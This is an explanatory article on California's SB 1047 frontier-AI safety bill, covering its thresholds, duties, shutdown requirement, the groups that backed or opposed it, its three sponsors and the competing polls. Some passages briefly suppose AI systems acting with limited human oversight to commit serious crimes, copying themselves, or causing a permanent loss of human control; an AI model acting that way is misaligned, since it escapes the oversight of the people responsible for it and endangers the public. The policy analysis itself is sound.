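# How civil-society groups divided over California's SB 1047

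## What SB 1047 would have done, and who had a stake in it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass casualties and very costly damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Civil-society groups mostly wanted AI regulated but disagreed about this bill, and much of the disagreement was about which models it covered and which harms it counted.

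### The bill's path

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 2 April | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears it |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June | The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee hears it |
| 15 August | The bill leaves its last Assembly committee with major amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
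| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Secondary accounts differ on the final vote totals. The official roll call in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August shows 48 ayes and 16 noes. Thirteen of the 77 members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote on the bill.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a page from a legislation-tracking service, lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between the introduced bill and the final one, so a group's letter from April may concern provisions that were removed by August. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, describes a version that would have applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or likely to perform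 about as well, regardless of training cost. Developers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had hazardous capabilities. The August amendments addressed some of the critics' objections and dropped the perjury penalty.

### Which models, and which harms

A frontier model is among the most capable and most expensive to train at a given time. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" more precisely. Its training had to use more than 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

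Developers often fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on new data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model in its own right if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

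Few firms could spend that much on one model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the June hearing, described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill's duties all referred to "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

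- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
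- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

### What developers would have had to do

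Most of the bill's requirements applied before training began. A developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy under the developer's control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed this point to reassure open-source programmers, who feared a kill switch in the models they used.

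The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol. It would have had to describe how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications by others, and under what conditions the company would shut the model down. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one.

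Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to run the assessment, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, the developer would have had to carry out yearly reviews, provide a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have had to check compliance every year.

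The governing standard was "reasonable care", familiar from ordinary negligence law. To judge whether a company had met it, a court could consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with what makers of similarly powerful models did. The committee's staff thought none of this onerous, in part because the big developers already claimed to perform such risk assessments. That argument is fair for the testing but weaker for the liability, since breaking a voluntary promise does not usually lead to legal action by the Attorney General.

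The bill would have let the Attorney General sue for penalties, damages and court orders. It would also have barred covered developers from preventing employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach of the developer's safety duties, or punishing them for it. Employees would also have been protected if they warned that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks would have had the same protections.

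### A blackout and a hiring tool

Suppose a model's training used 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing power. An attacker gets precise, working instructions from it for breaking into the systems that run California's power grid. The resulting blackout does $2 billion of damage.

The model meets both tests for coverage. The grid is critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as assets and systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. The damage is well over $500 million. This is a critical harm unless an ordinary person could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

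The developer would be liable only if the Attorney General also showed a violation, such as skipping the tests in its protocol or releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. The penalty could then reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, here $15 million, and 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later one. Those sums are small compared with $2 billion, and the damages the state could also seek would probably have worried a developer more.

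If the blackout had done $300 million of damage and caused no mass casualties, it would not have met the bill's threshold for cyberattacks. If the model had cost $40 million to train, the bill would have placed no safety duties on its developer, whatever the damage.

A small vendor might build a résumé-screening program for $200,000 that rejects applicants by race. The program would fall below SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds, so the vendor would have no duties under the bill. If the vendor had built the program on top of the $150 million model, a covered model would be involved, but the bill still would not reach the discrimination. The program would have caused no deaths or infrastructure failures, and a lost job offer is not the death, injury or property loss that the provision on autonomous conduct required.

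The rejected applicant would not have lost anything either. California law already forbade racial discrimination in hiring, and the California Legislature specified in the bill that its duties added to existing law and did not limit any existing right or remedy. She would have kept the same legal claim, but it would have been just as hard to find out that a program had turned her down. Covered developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel through which staff could report violations of the bill's safety rules "or any other law", which would include civil-rights law. This could have helped her, but only if the software that rejected her came from a very large AI company and its employees noticed the violation.

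### Who else the bill touched

SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and keep the records for seven years.

A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations. The bill reserved one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry, AI safety, weapons expertise and infrastructure cybersecurity, and two for academics. The Senate Rules Committee could fill the remaining two as it liked. The bill reserved no seat for labor, civil rights or consumer advocates.

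Another part of the bill addressed those interests by proposing CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to the computing power AI research needs. The bill would only have created a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget. The consortium's members were to come from a pool that included universities, labor organizations, ethicists and consumer rights advocates. A group concerned mainly with who benefits from AI could therefore find something to like in the bill even if it cared little about bioweapons.

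### Catastrophic risk and present harms

The blackout is an example of catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of a critical harm, up to and including human extinction. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The hiring tool is an example of present harms, the harms AI already causes through discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and the unfair management of workers.

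"Catastrophic" describes a harm's size and "present" describes its timing, so a harm can be both. A cyberattack that shut down a state's hospitals tomorrow would be an example. In the argument over SB 1047, though, people mostly used the terms as rival descriptions of what AI law should address.

Existential risk from AI became a subject of public debate the year before SB 1047 was introduced. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists. Critics answered that such fears were speculative and drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. The center's political arm later sponsored SB 1047, so the bill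 was part of this dispute from the start.

SB 1047's connection to extinction is less clear than either side tended to assume. The final text never uses the word "extinction", and its findings refer to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with an open letter warning of human extinction, then recommended the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of that danger. People who saw it as an extinction bill therefore had some basis for that view.

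Safety groups are organizations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many developed around technical research, and they tend to look first at what the next generation of models might do. Harms-focused groups are the rights, privacy, labor and justice organizations whose main AI work concerns present harms. They tend to start with people who have already lost a job, a benefit or their privacy. These are tendencies, and individuals move between the two groups or belong to both. In the letter at the head of the committee's analysis, for example, current and former employees of AI companies listed the entrenchment of inequality and the spread of misinformation in the same sentence as extinction. Unions, youth organizations and women's groups fit neither label neatly.

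### How an outside group takes a position

Organizations that want to influence a California bill usually write to its author and to the committees that will hear it. Committee staff then list them by position in the published analysis, with positions that go beyond "for" and "against". These labels matter because newspapers and campaigners later count names from the lists.

The outside organizations most deeply involved in a California bill are its sponsors, which propose or champion it and work on it with the legislator who carries it, known in California as the author. SB 1047 had three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, and each had its own reasons for backing the bill. National tracking sites use "sponsor" to mean a legislator, so LegiScan's label for SB 1047, "Partisan Bill (Democrat 4-0)", refers to four Democratic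 legislators.

A group that registers "support" or "oppose" wants the bill passed or defeated as it stands. The conditional positions are the ones that get misreported. Suppose a privacy organization likes the audits but dislikes the duty on cloud companies to keep records about their customers. If it registers "support if amended", it withholds support until the bill's author changes the record-keeping clause. If it registers "oppose unless amended", it opposes the bill until then. It might request exactly the same change in either letter. The choice reflects how bad the group thinks the bill would be without the change, and also tactics, since an author may work harder to remove an opponent than to gain another supporter.

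These positions do not change automatically when a bill is amended. A group that gets what it asked for has to write again to support the bill or withdraw its opposition, and a small organization may not do so in the last week of August. Groups can also write to the governor after the final vote, but by then no committee will list their positions.

Other groups took no position on SB 1047. A group may have studied the bill and chosen to stay neutral, had members who could not agree, been using its limited staff time on another bill, or never looked at SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee counted dozens of AI bills before the legislature that spring.

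## Which groups supported, opposed or stayed off the record

Two lists of registered positions are the best evidence of where groups stood, though both predate the peak of lobbying in July and August. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters and nine opponents in its analysis for the 2 April hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents for 18 June, plus four groups whose positions depended on amendments. On both lists, safety groups and small technology firms make up most of the support, and business interests make up all of the outright opposition. No civil-rights, privacy or racial-justice organization is registered as an opponent on either list.

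### The April and June lists

The committees printed the names without grouping them. Sorted by main activity, they come out like this:

| Kind of organization | Support, April | Support, June | Oppose, April | Oppose, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| AI firms, other companies and investors | 20 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Labor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other civil society and universities | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
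| Trade and business associations | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 41 | 39 | 9 | 19 |

A few placements are debatable. Gladstone AI is a company, but its business is advising on the dangers of advanced AI, so it is in the first row. AE Studio, which sells software development and also does safety research, is in the second. Groups such as Paper Farms and Enh Alpha LLC are in the second row by default, because their names reveal very little. Moving any of these would change little, since the first two rows together hold 36 of the 41 supporters in April and 33 of the 39 in June.

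The safety groups range from research organizations such as Redwood Research to student clubs at Harvard and MIT. The companies are mostly startups, along with a marketing agency and at least two venture capital firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are on neither the support list nor the opposition list. So the companies that registered support were mostly not the ones the bill would have regulated, and a startup risks little by endorsing rules for its largest rivals. Startups might even have gained from the bill, because its April and June versions would have required cloud companies to publish their prices and stop discriminating between customers.

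The number of names may overstate the number of independent opinions. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported in July that Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, had mocked a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. The movement's donors fund much of the work on AI safety. "EA just doing EA things," Tan wrote. This is a fair point about counting, since a dozen organizations that share funders and a worldview are not a dozen separate endorsements, but it has no bearing on whether the bill was good. The same point applies to the bill's opponents, because many of the trade associations acted through a single coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber).

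The only labor organization on the April list of supporters was the Iron Workers' district council for California. The June list also had only one, SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union. Yet the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its April summary that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" backed the bill. Eleven weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the support to "a variety of advocacy groups" instead. Anyone who read only the summaries would have thought that the coalition had changed, but 36 of the same names appeared on both lists.

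Indivisible CA StateStrong, a network of progressive activists, appeared as a supporter on both the April and June lists. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI systems, appeared only in April, while the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University first appeared in June. Apart from the sponsors, safety groups and companies, the June supporters were SEIU California, Indivisible, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman. Other unions, Hollywood figures and women's groups announced their support too late for either list.

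Two civil-liberties organizations registered "support if amended" in June: the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group based in San Francisco, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance. Two trade groups took the position "oppose unless amended": BSA, which represents software companies, and California Life Sciences, whose lobbyist wanted an exemption for the life sciences industry.

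### The opponents

All nine of the April opponents were still listed as opponents in June, and ten more had joined them. The newcomers included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association, as one would expect, but also the California Land Title Association, an alliance of fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, a road-safety trade group. The two individual companies, judging by their names, were in insurance and managed care. The groups outside technology probably had no strong views of their own on frontier models. More likely they were following CalChamber's lead, as business associations in Sacramento often do.

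In June, CalChamber objected mainly that the bill regulated the technology itself instead of high-risk uses, and that developers would be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, argued that special treatment for the biggest models would entrench the companies that already had them. Although it opposed the bill, it praised the CalCompute provision.

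By August the coalition had stopped asking for changes. The California Chamber of Commerce's *FLOOR ALERT*, a flyer urging legislators to vote no, said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The bill's text contradicts some of the flyer's claims. For example, the flyer complained that "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, but a phishing campaign would have counted only as part of an attack that met the bill's high threshold for deaths or damage. More reasonably, it objected that a test based on computing power and cost would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train.

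The flyer also says that many of the coalition's members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, whose signatories were leading AI companies. This suggests that some large developers were represented on the lists after all, by their trade associations.

### Who came to the hearing

At the June hearing, each side could call two main witnesses, who had two minutes each. Anyone else could give their name, organization and position at the microphone. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), lets readers compare the people who spoke with the names in the written record.

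Four of the 39 listed supporters spoke: the three sponsors and SEIU California. Eight of the 19 listed opponents had someone speak for them, as did both groups that were opposed unless amended. A student club in Massachusetts can send a letter to Sacramento much more easily than it can send a lobbyist, so the number of groups listed is a poor measure of how hard a side was working.

Even the groups that attended had limited staff time. The SEIU lobbyist reached the microphone after the opponents had finished and explained that she had been trying to be in two places at once. EFF's representative stated the group's position in the middle of the line of opponents, which the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said had thrown her off. A casual observer might well have recorded EFF as opposed.

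The transcript also includes organizations missing from the June list. The Bay Area Council, a business group, opposed the bill. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came with Wiener to answer technical questions, although METR is on neither list. The first opposing witness came from a San Diego company that uses AI to forecast the weather for farmers and landowners. He conceded that the bill would not cover his company's model, but feared that costs imposed on large developers would reach small ones.

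The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that had organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems, was on the April list but not the June one, though it still supported the bill. Its representative, Landon Klein, spoke in favor of the bill at the June hearing and was still defending it to the press in late August. The lists came from committees in different houses, and a letter that one committee had on file may never have reached the other. The Iron Workers, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and the AI company Imbue were also on the April list but not the June one, so their absence is not good evidence that any of them changed its mind.

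Listed positions can also be out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its 2025 analysis of SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier models, that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after amendments went into print late the previous week. The positions in the June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 may be out of date for the same reason, since the committee's own amendments rewrote much of the bill. CalChamber's lobbyist told the members that day that her organization was still reviewing those amendments.

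### Positions taken after June

Much of the opposition that later became well known never appeared on the April or June lists, and a count based on the June list would leave out all the opponents named here. Local News Matters (2024) described letters to lawmakers from Meta and Google, and another from Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders, who claimed the bill could "kill California tech". Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill by the end of August.

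Opposition also came from outside business. CalChamber (2024) publicized letters from a senior member of Congress and from academic researchers at Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses. As the bill neared the governor's desk, Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* listed the signers of a letter urging a veto. Most were business groups, but the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, two think tanks that generally favor light regulation, also signed. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* publicized another coalition letter, whose signers included the American Consumer Institute. Despite its name, the institute is a free-market research group, and its signature does not represent the view of the consumer movement.

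Open-source organizations also objected. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, they told him that the definitions were still vague and that the computing thresholds would go out of date. By August the critics therefore included nonprofits, but the ones in these letters were free-market and open-source groups, not groups that mainly work on discrimination or workers' rights.

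In July, Goldman described Anthropic as having stepped back from supporting the bill because its chief executive thought such regulation premature. But after the August amendments, the company offered cautious support.

### The groups that were missing

Several organizations one might expect to find in a debate over AI regulation are on neither list. They include ACLU California Action, the American Civil Liberties Union's lobbying arm in the state; TechEquity, which works on technology's effects on workers and tenants; Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology; and the California Labor Federation, the umbrella body for the state's unions. None of the four spoke at the June hearing. The state's main consumer organizations are also missing, and the closest thing to a racial-justice group on either list is the Latino Community Foundation.

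TechEquity is the easiest group to misclassify, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted its AI principles approvingly in the committee's analysis of SB 1047. Being quoted there did not amount to endorsing the bill. The principles are that people affected by AI should have a say in it, that developers and vendors should have to prove their tools do no harm, and that regulators must confront concentrated power. Several of these ideas fit SB 1047 quite well, but they come from a general statement of March 2024, and committee staff used them as background on AI regulation before turning to existential risk.

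The absence of these groups from the lists of supporters and opponents does not mean they opposed the bill. Civil-rights lobbyists with limited time had an obvious alternative in AB 2930, a bill on automated decision tools that was before the Legislature in the same session. A group that thought the Legislature should focus on hiring software rather than bioweapons would have had no specific clause to object to in SB 1047, and perhaps no reason to want the bill defeated. It would probably have submitted nothing, and would look the same on the lists as a group that had never heard of the bill.

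The larger organizations' silence is still weak evidence that, in the spring, they did not expect SB 1047 to seriously hurt the people they represent. If they had, at least one or two would probably have written in to oppose it, since registering a position takes little more than a letter and even Oakland Privacy, a small volunteer-based group, registered one. By the same reasoning, few of them can have thought passing the bill was a priority.

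### Two camps?

The press mostly described the fight as a clash between two sides of the technology industry. Wiener encouraged this by comparing the sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs of *West Side Story*. Goldman described them as AI safety experts and some of tech's top venture capitalists, though she added that the gang-war image understated the issues. Axios also said the bill had divided the tech world.

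The lists support half of this two-camp account. Safety groups, together with companies that were often close to them, were the core of the organized support. But the only venture capitalists on the April and June lists are supporters. That reflects the limits of the lists more than any error by the reporters, since Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were plainly lobbying hard against the bill. The two-camp account leaves out organizations that were not mainly in technology, from SEIU to the barricade suppliers, and those whose support or opposition was conditional. Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more accurate in September, noting that the bill had prominent supporters and detractors in industry, government and civil society.

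After the Assembly vote, Senator Wiener's office thanked a coalition from industry, academia and civil society. That description is true of the June list but generous, because its only academic members were one university and a few student or training programs.

Two privacy organizations registered conditional support for SB 1047, and most other harms-focused groups were absent from the lists. The lists therefore offer even less evidence for the second version of the two-camp story, in which safety groups and harms-focused groups were on opposite sides. If the two movements were in deep conflict over the bill, they did not express it through registered opposition.

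Some critics wanted a stronger bill. In August a writer for Tech Policy Press complained that business lobbying had effectively erased the bill's enforcement and turned its requirements into suggestions. That overstates it, because the Attorney General could still have sued after a harm occurred. Someone with this view could have ended up supporting the bill, opposing it or giving up on it, and a list of names would not show how their reasons differed from those of people who took the same position for the opposite reason.

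## Why three different organizations sponsored the bill

SB 1047's three sponsors worked on different causes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted to prevent catastrophes, and Economic Security California Action wanted to weaken a few companies' hold on AI. Encode Justice was a youth organization that had started out fighting biased algorithms. All three defended the whole bill in public, but they gave different reasons.

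### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

The Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. Pirate Wires (2024), an online magazine about the technology industry, reported that the center created this arm partly because Senator Wiener had contacted it and it wanted to do more direct policy work. So Wiener had some part in creating one of his bill's sponsors. The magazine's reporter, Sanjana Friedman, put the center's grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder tied to effective altruism, at about $10 million. That figure does not show who paid for the lobbying.

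In its letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsor quoted the extinction statement but gave more space to more immediate dangers. It cited a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that unchecked AI could lead to a financial meltdown. It mentioned new AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions without human oversight. It also quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which thought it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

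METR claims only that, without checking, nobody can rule out that the next models will be dangerous. That claim leads naturally to a bill built around testing. Someone who found talk of extinction absurd could still accept the argument. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people could support the bill without finding killer-AI scenarios plausible.

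The bill's backers also had a reason to work in Sacramento instead of Washington. According to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024), they feared that a second Trump presidency would undo federal work on AI safety.

Semafor named Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as one of the bill's chief backers. Pirate Wires said the lobbying arm helped draft the bill, and The American Prospect said Hendrycks did, though neither attributed particular clauses to him. He was also the safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He told Time that he held no equity in xAI and took a $1 annual salary to avoid conflicts of interest.

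In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company that had launched publicly that week. The magazine argued that the company's tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data SB 1047 would require, so he might profit from a law that his own organization had helped write. Hendrycks replied on X that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser (Fortune 2024). Gray Swan (2024) confirmed that he was giving up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and said that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million.

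The charge was reasonable when critics made it, because a company that sells AI security could gain from a law that makes large developers test and document their models, even if it never performs an audit. But the history of the audit clause does not fit the idea that Hendrycks wrote it for his own benefit. In April the bill only required developers to use outside auditors "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute then suggested either state audits or compulsory independent ones, and in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the compulsory audits in its own amendments. The sponsors may have encouraged that change, but after Hendrycks divested, he had no shares in Gray Swan that could rise in value if the bill passed.

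### Economic Security California Action

Economic Security California Action had little in common with an AI safety center. It belonged to the Economic Security Project, a national progressive network best known for promoting guaranteed income. In its statement on the Senate vote, Economic Security California Action (2024) described its national affiliate as an advocacy organization that made grants and ran campaigns to "build economic power for all Americans".

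Its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the cloud computing power companies need to build AI products, and to the large models that companies often need but haven't trained themselves. It said the three also owned businesses further up and down the supply chain, so they could offer some competitors better prices than others, which put startups they didn't own at a disadvantage.

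This is more convincing for computing power than for models. The committee's examples of frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and only Gemini Ultra belonged to one of the three companies. But Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so the companies had a financial interest in all three models.

The bill's pricing rules responded to this complaint. They would have required cloud companies, and developers who sold access to covered models, to publish a uniform price schedule. Suppose a cloud company owns part of a legal-software startup and rents it computing power at half the usual price. A competing startup might never find out. With a public schedule, the competitor could see what a given quantity and quality of computing cost, and would have grounds for complaint if the cloud company charged it more.

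The rules were weaker than the sponsor made them sound, and would mainly have added transparency. Economic Security told the committee that the bill "disallows price discrimination", but the committee's summary of the text refers to "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity", much of which was presumably illegal already. The price schedules would also have been subject to the seller's terms of service, which left some room for a company to favor certain customers.

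The pricing rules were in the bill when Wiener introduced it and were still there on 18 June. After that, they are harder to trace through the sponsors' statements. *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Economic Security California Action's statement on the August vote, praised CalCompute and did not mention prices. But the organization's May statement had not mentioned prices either, when the rules were certainly in the bill, so the omission does not show whether they survived the August amendments. It does suggest that Economic Security cared more about CalCompute, or at least found it easier to promote.

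### What became of CalCompute

The idea for CalCompute came from Economic Security, according to Astral Codex Ten, which cited anonymous supporters of the bill. The idea addressed a gap between industry and academia. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a *Washington Post* report that Meta was aiming for 350,000 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Stanford's natural-language research group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academics produced three.

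The April version of the bill required California's Department of Technology to create a cloud platform that the state would fully own and host, with staff to run it and help people use it. The platform was mainly for research on deploying large AI models safely, but startups and community groups would also have had access. Academics could have used it to study large models without asking a technology company for help, though even this version would probably not have let a university compete with Google, because covered models cost so much to train.

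The bill's supporters never secured the money for CalCompute. The April version allowed private donations, and the Future of Life Institute warned that these would probably come from the same companies the bill regulated, which could then influence the project. A letter to the speaker of the Assembly criticizing the bill, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, backed CalCompute but noted that its funding was still unclear.

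In June Wiener agreed to work on placing the cluster within the state's university system. By the end of August the bill contained only an unfunded plan for a cluster. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, opponents complained that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never be built. They were right about the text. On the day of the Assembly vote, Teri Olle, Economic Security's director, still said that the bill "democratizes access to AI development" through the cluster, though that now depended on future budgets.

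### Encode Justice

Sneha Revanur was a high-school student in California when she founded Encode Justice in 2020 to campaign against Proposition 25, a ballot measure to replace cash bail with risk assessments. These use an algorithm to help predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime, and Revanur feared the algorithms would reproduce racial bias. Voters rejected the measure, and Encode began campaigning on other AI issues. By 2024, Astral Codex Ten reported, it was calling itself a movement of a thousand young people across every inhabited continent.

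Bail algorithms are a clear case of a present harm, but the passages of Encode's letter that the Senate committee printed don't mention bias. In them, Encode listed safety testing, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous abilities and monitoring after release, and said small startups would carry no new burden. Much of this could have come from an AI company's own safety policy, as Encode more or less acknowledged when it pointed out that leading companies already followed these practices.

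Revanur came closer to connecting the two causes when Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, she said that society had to steer AI in a beneficial direction and called SB 1047 "a critical piece of this puzzle". Other pieces could include laws against algorithmic discrimination, so she could support the bill without thinking that catastrophe mattered more than bias. She also said the bill would protect "our generation and future generations" of Californians, and a youth organization has an obvious reason to care about dangers that might take decades to arrive.

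This shows that the two causes are compatible, but not that one helps the other. Revanur did not claim that SB 1047 would help defendants facing a biased risk score, and it would have helped them very little. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Senator Scott Wiener's office that the bill would protect the public from "potential AI related harms", a phrase that could cover almost any harm from AI.

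Encode could have made a stronger argument by pointing out what its two campaigns had in common. In both, a powerful institution wants to use a system whose mistakes will mostly hurt other people, and campaigners ask for evidence beforehand that it is safe. Someone who objects to untested risk scores in a courtroom might well object to untested frontier models for the same reason. Many of Encode's members may have seen it this way, but the organization's statements on SB 1047 did not make the argument explicitly.

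### The sponsors' polls

Two of the sponsors' organizations used polls to argue that the public agreed with them. The Action Fund commissioned a poll from David Binder Research in May, and Economic Security's national affiliate commissioned one from YouGov in September. CalChamber ran a poll in August and got very different results. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, then wrote a fourth poll with a critic of the bill.

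| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% |
| Bold Decision, for CalChamber | 9–12 August | over 1,000 likely California voters | 28% |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% |

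Most of the gap comes from the wording. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release and add reasonable safeguards if the tests showed that a system could do catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. This fairly summarizes the bill's main duties, but it mentions no costs or opposing arguments, and few people would probably oppose reasonable safeguards against harms that severe.

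CalChamber asked a worse question. It told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. After that introduction, 46 percent opposed the bill. A CalChamber representative told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. The amounts are realistic for a covered model, but few people would describe a company that can afford to train one as a small startup. Wiener said the poll described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

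AIPI's earlier polls had found support rising from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August, and critics objected to those polls too. So its director wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, respondents read that the bill might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, but might also prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons. They favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent.

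This poll is the best evidence of what Californians thought, because each side had a chance to object to the wording. It also suggests that support for the bill was not very firm. When respondents weighed a longer set of arguments, including the claim that AI law should focus on current harms, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they learned which public figures and groups were on each side, the split was 48 to 33. The lead shrank as respondents heard more about the disagreement, though the numbers are not strictly comparable because the questions differed.

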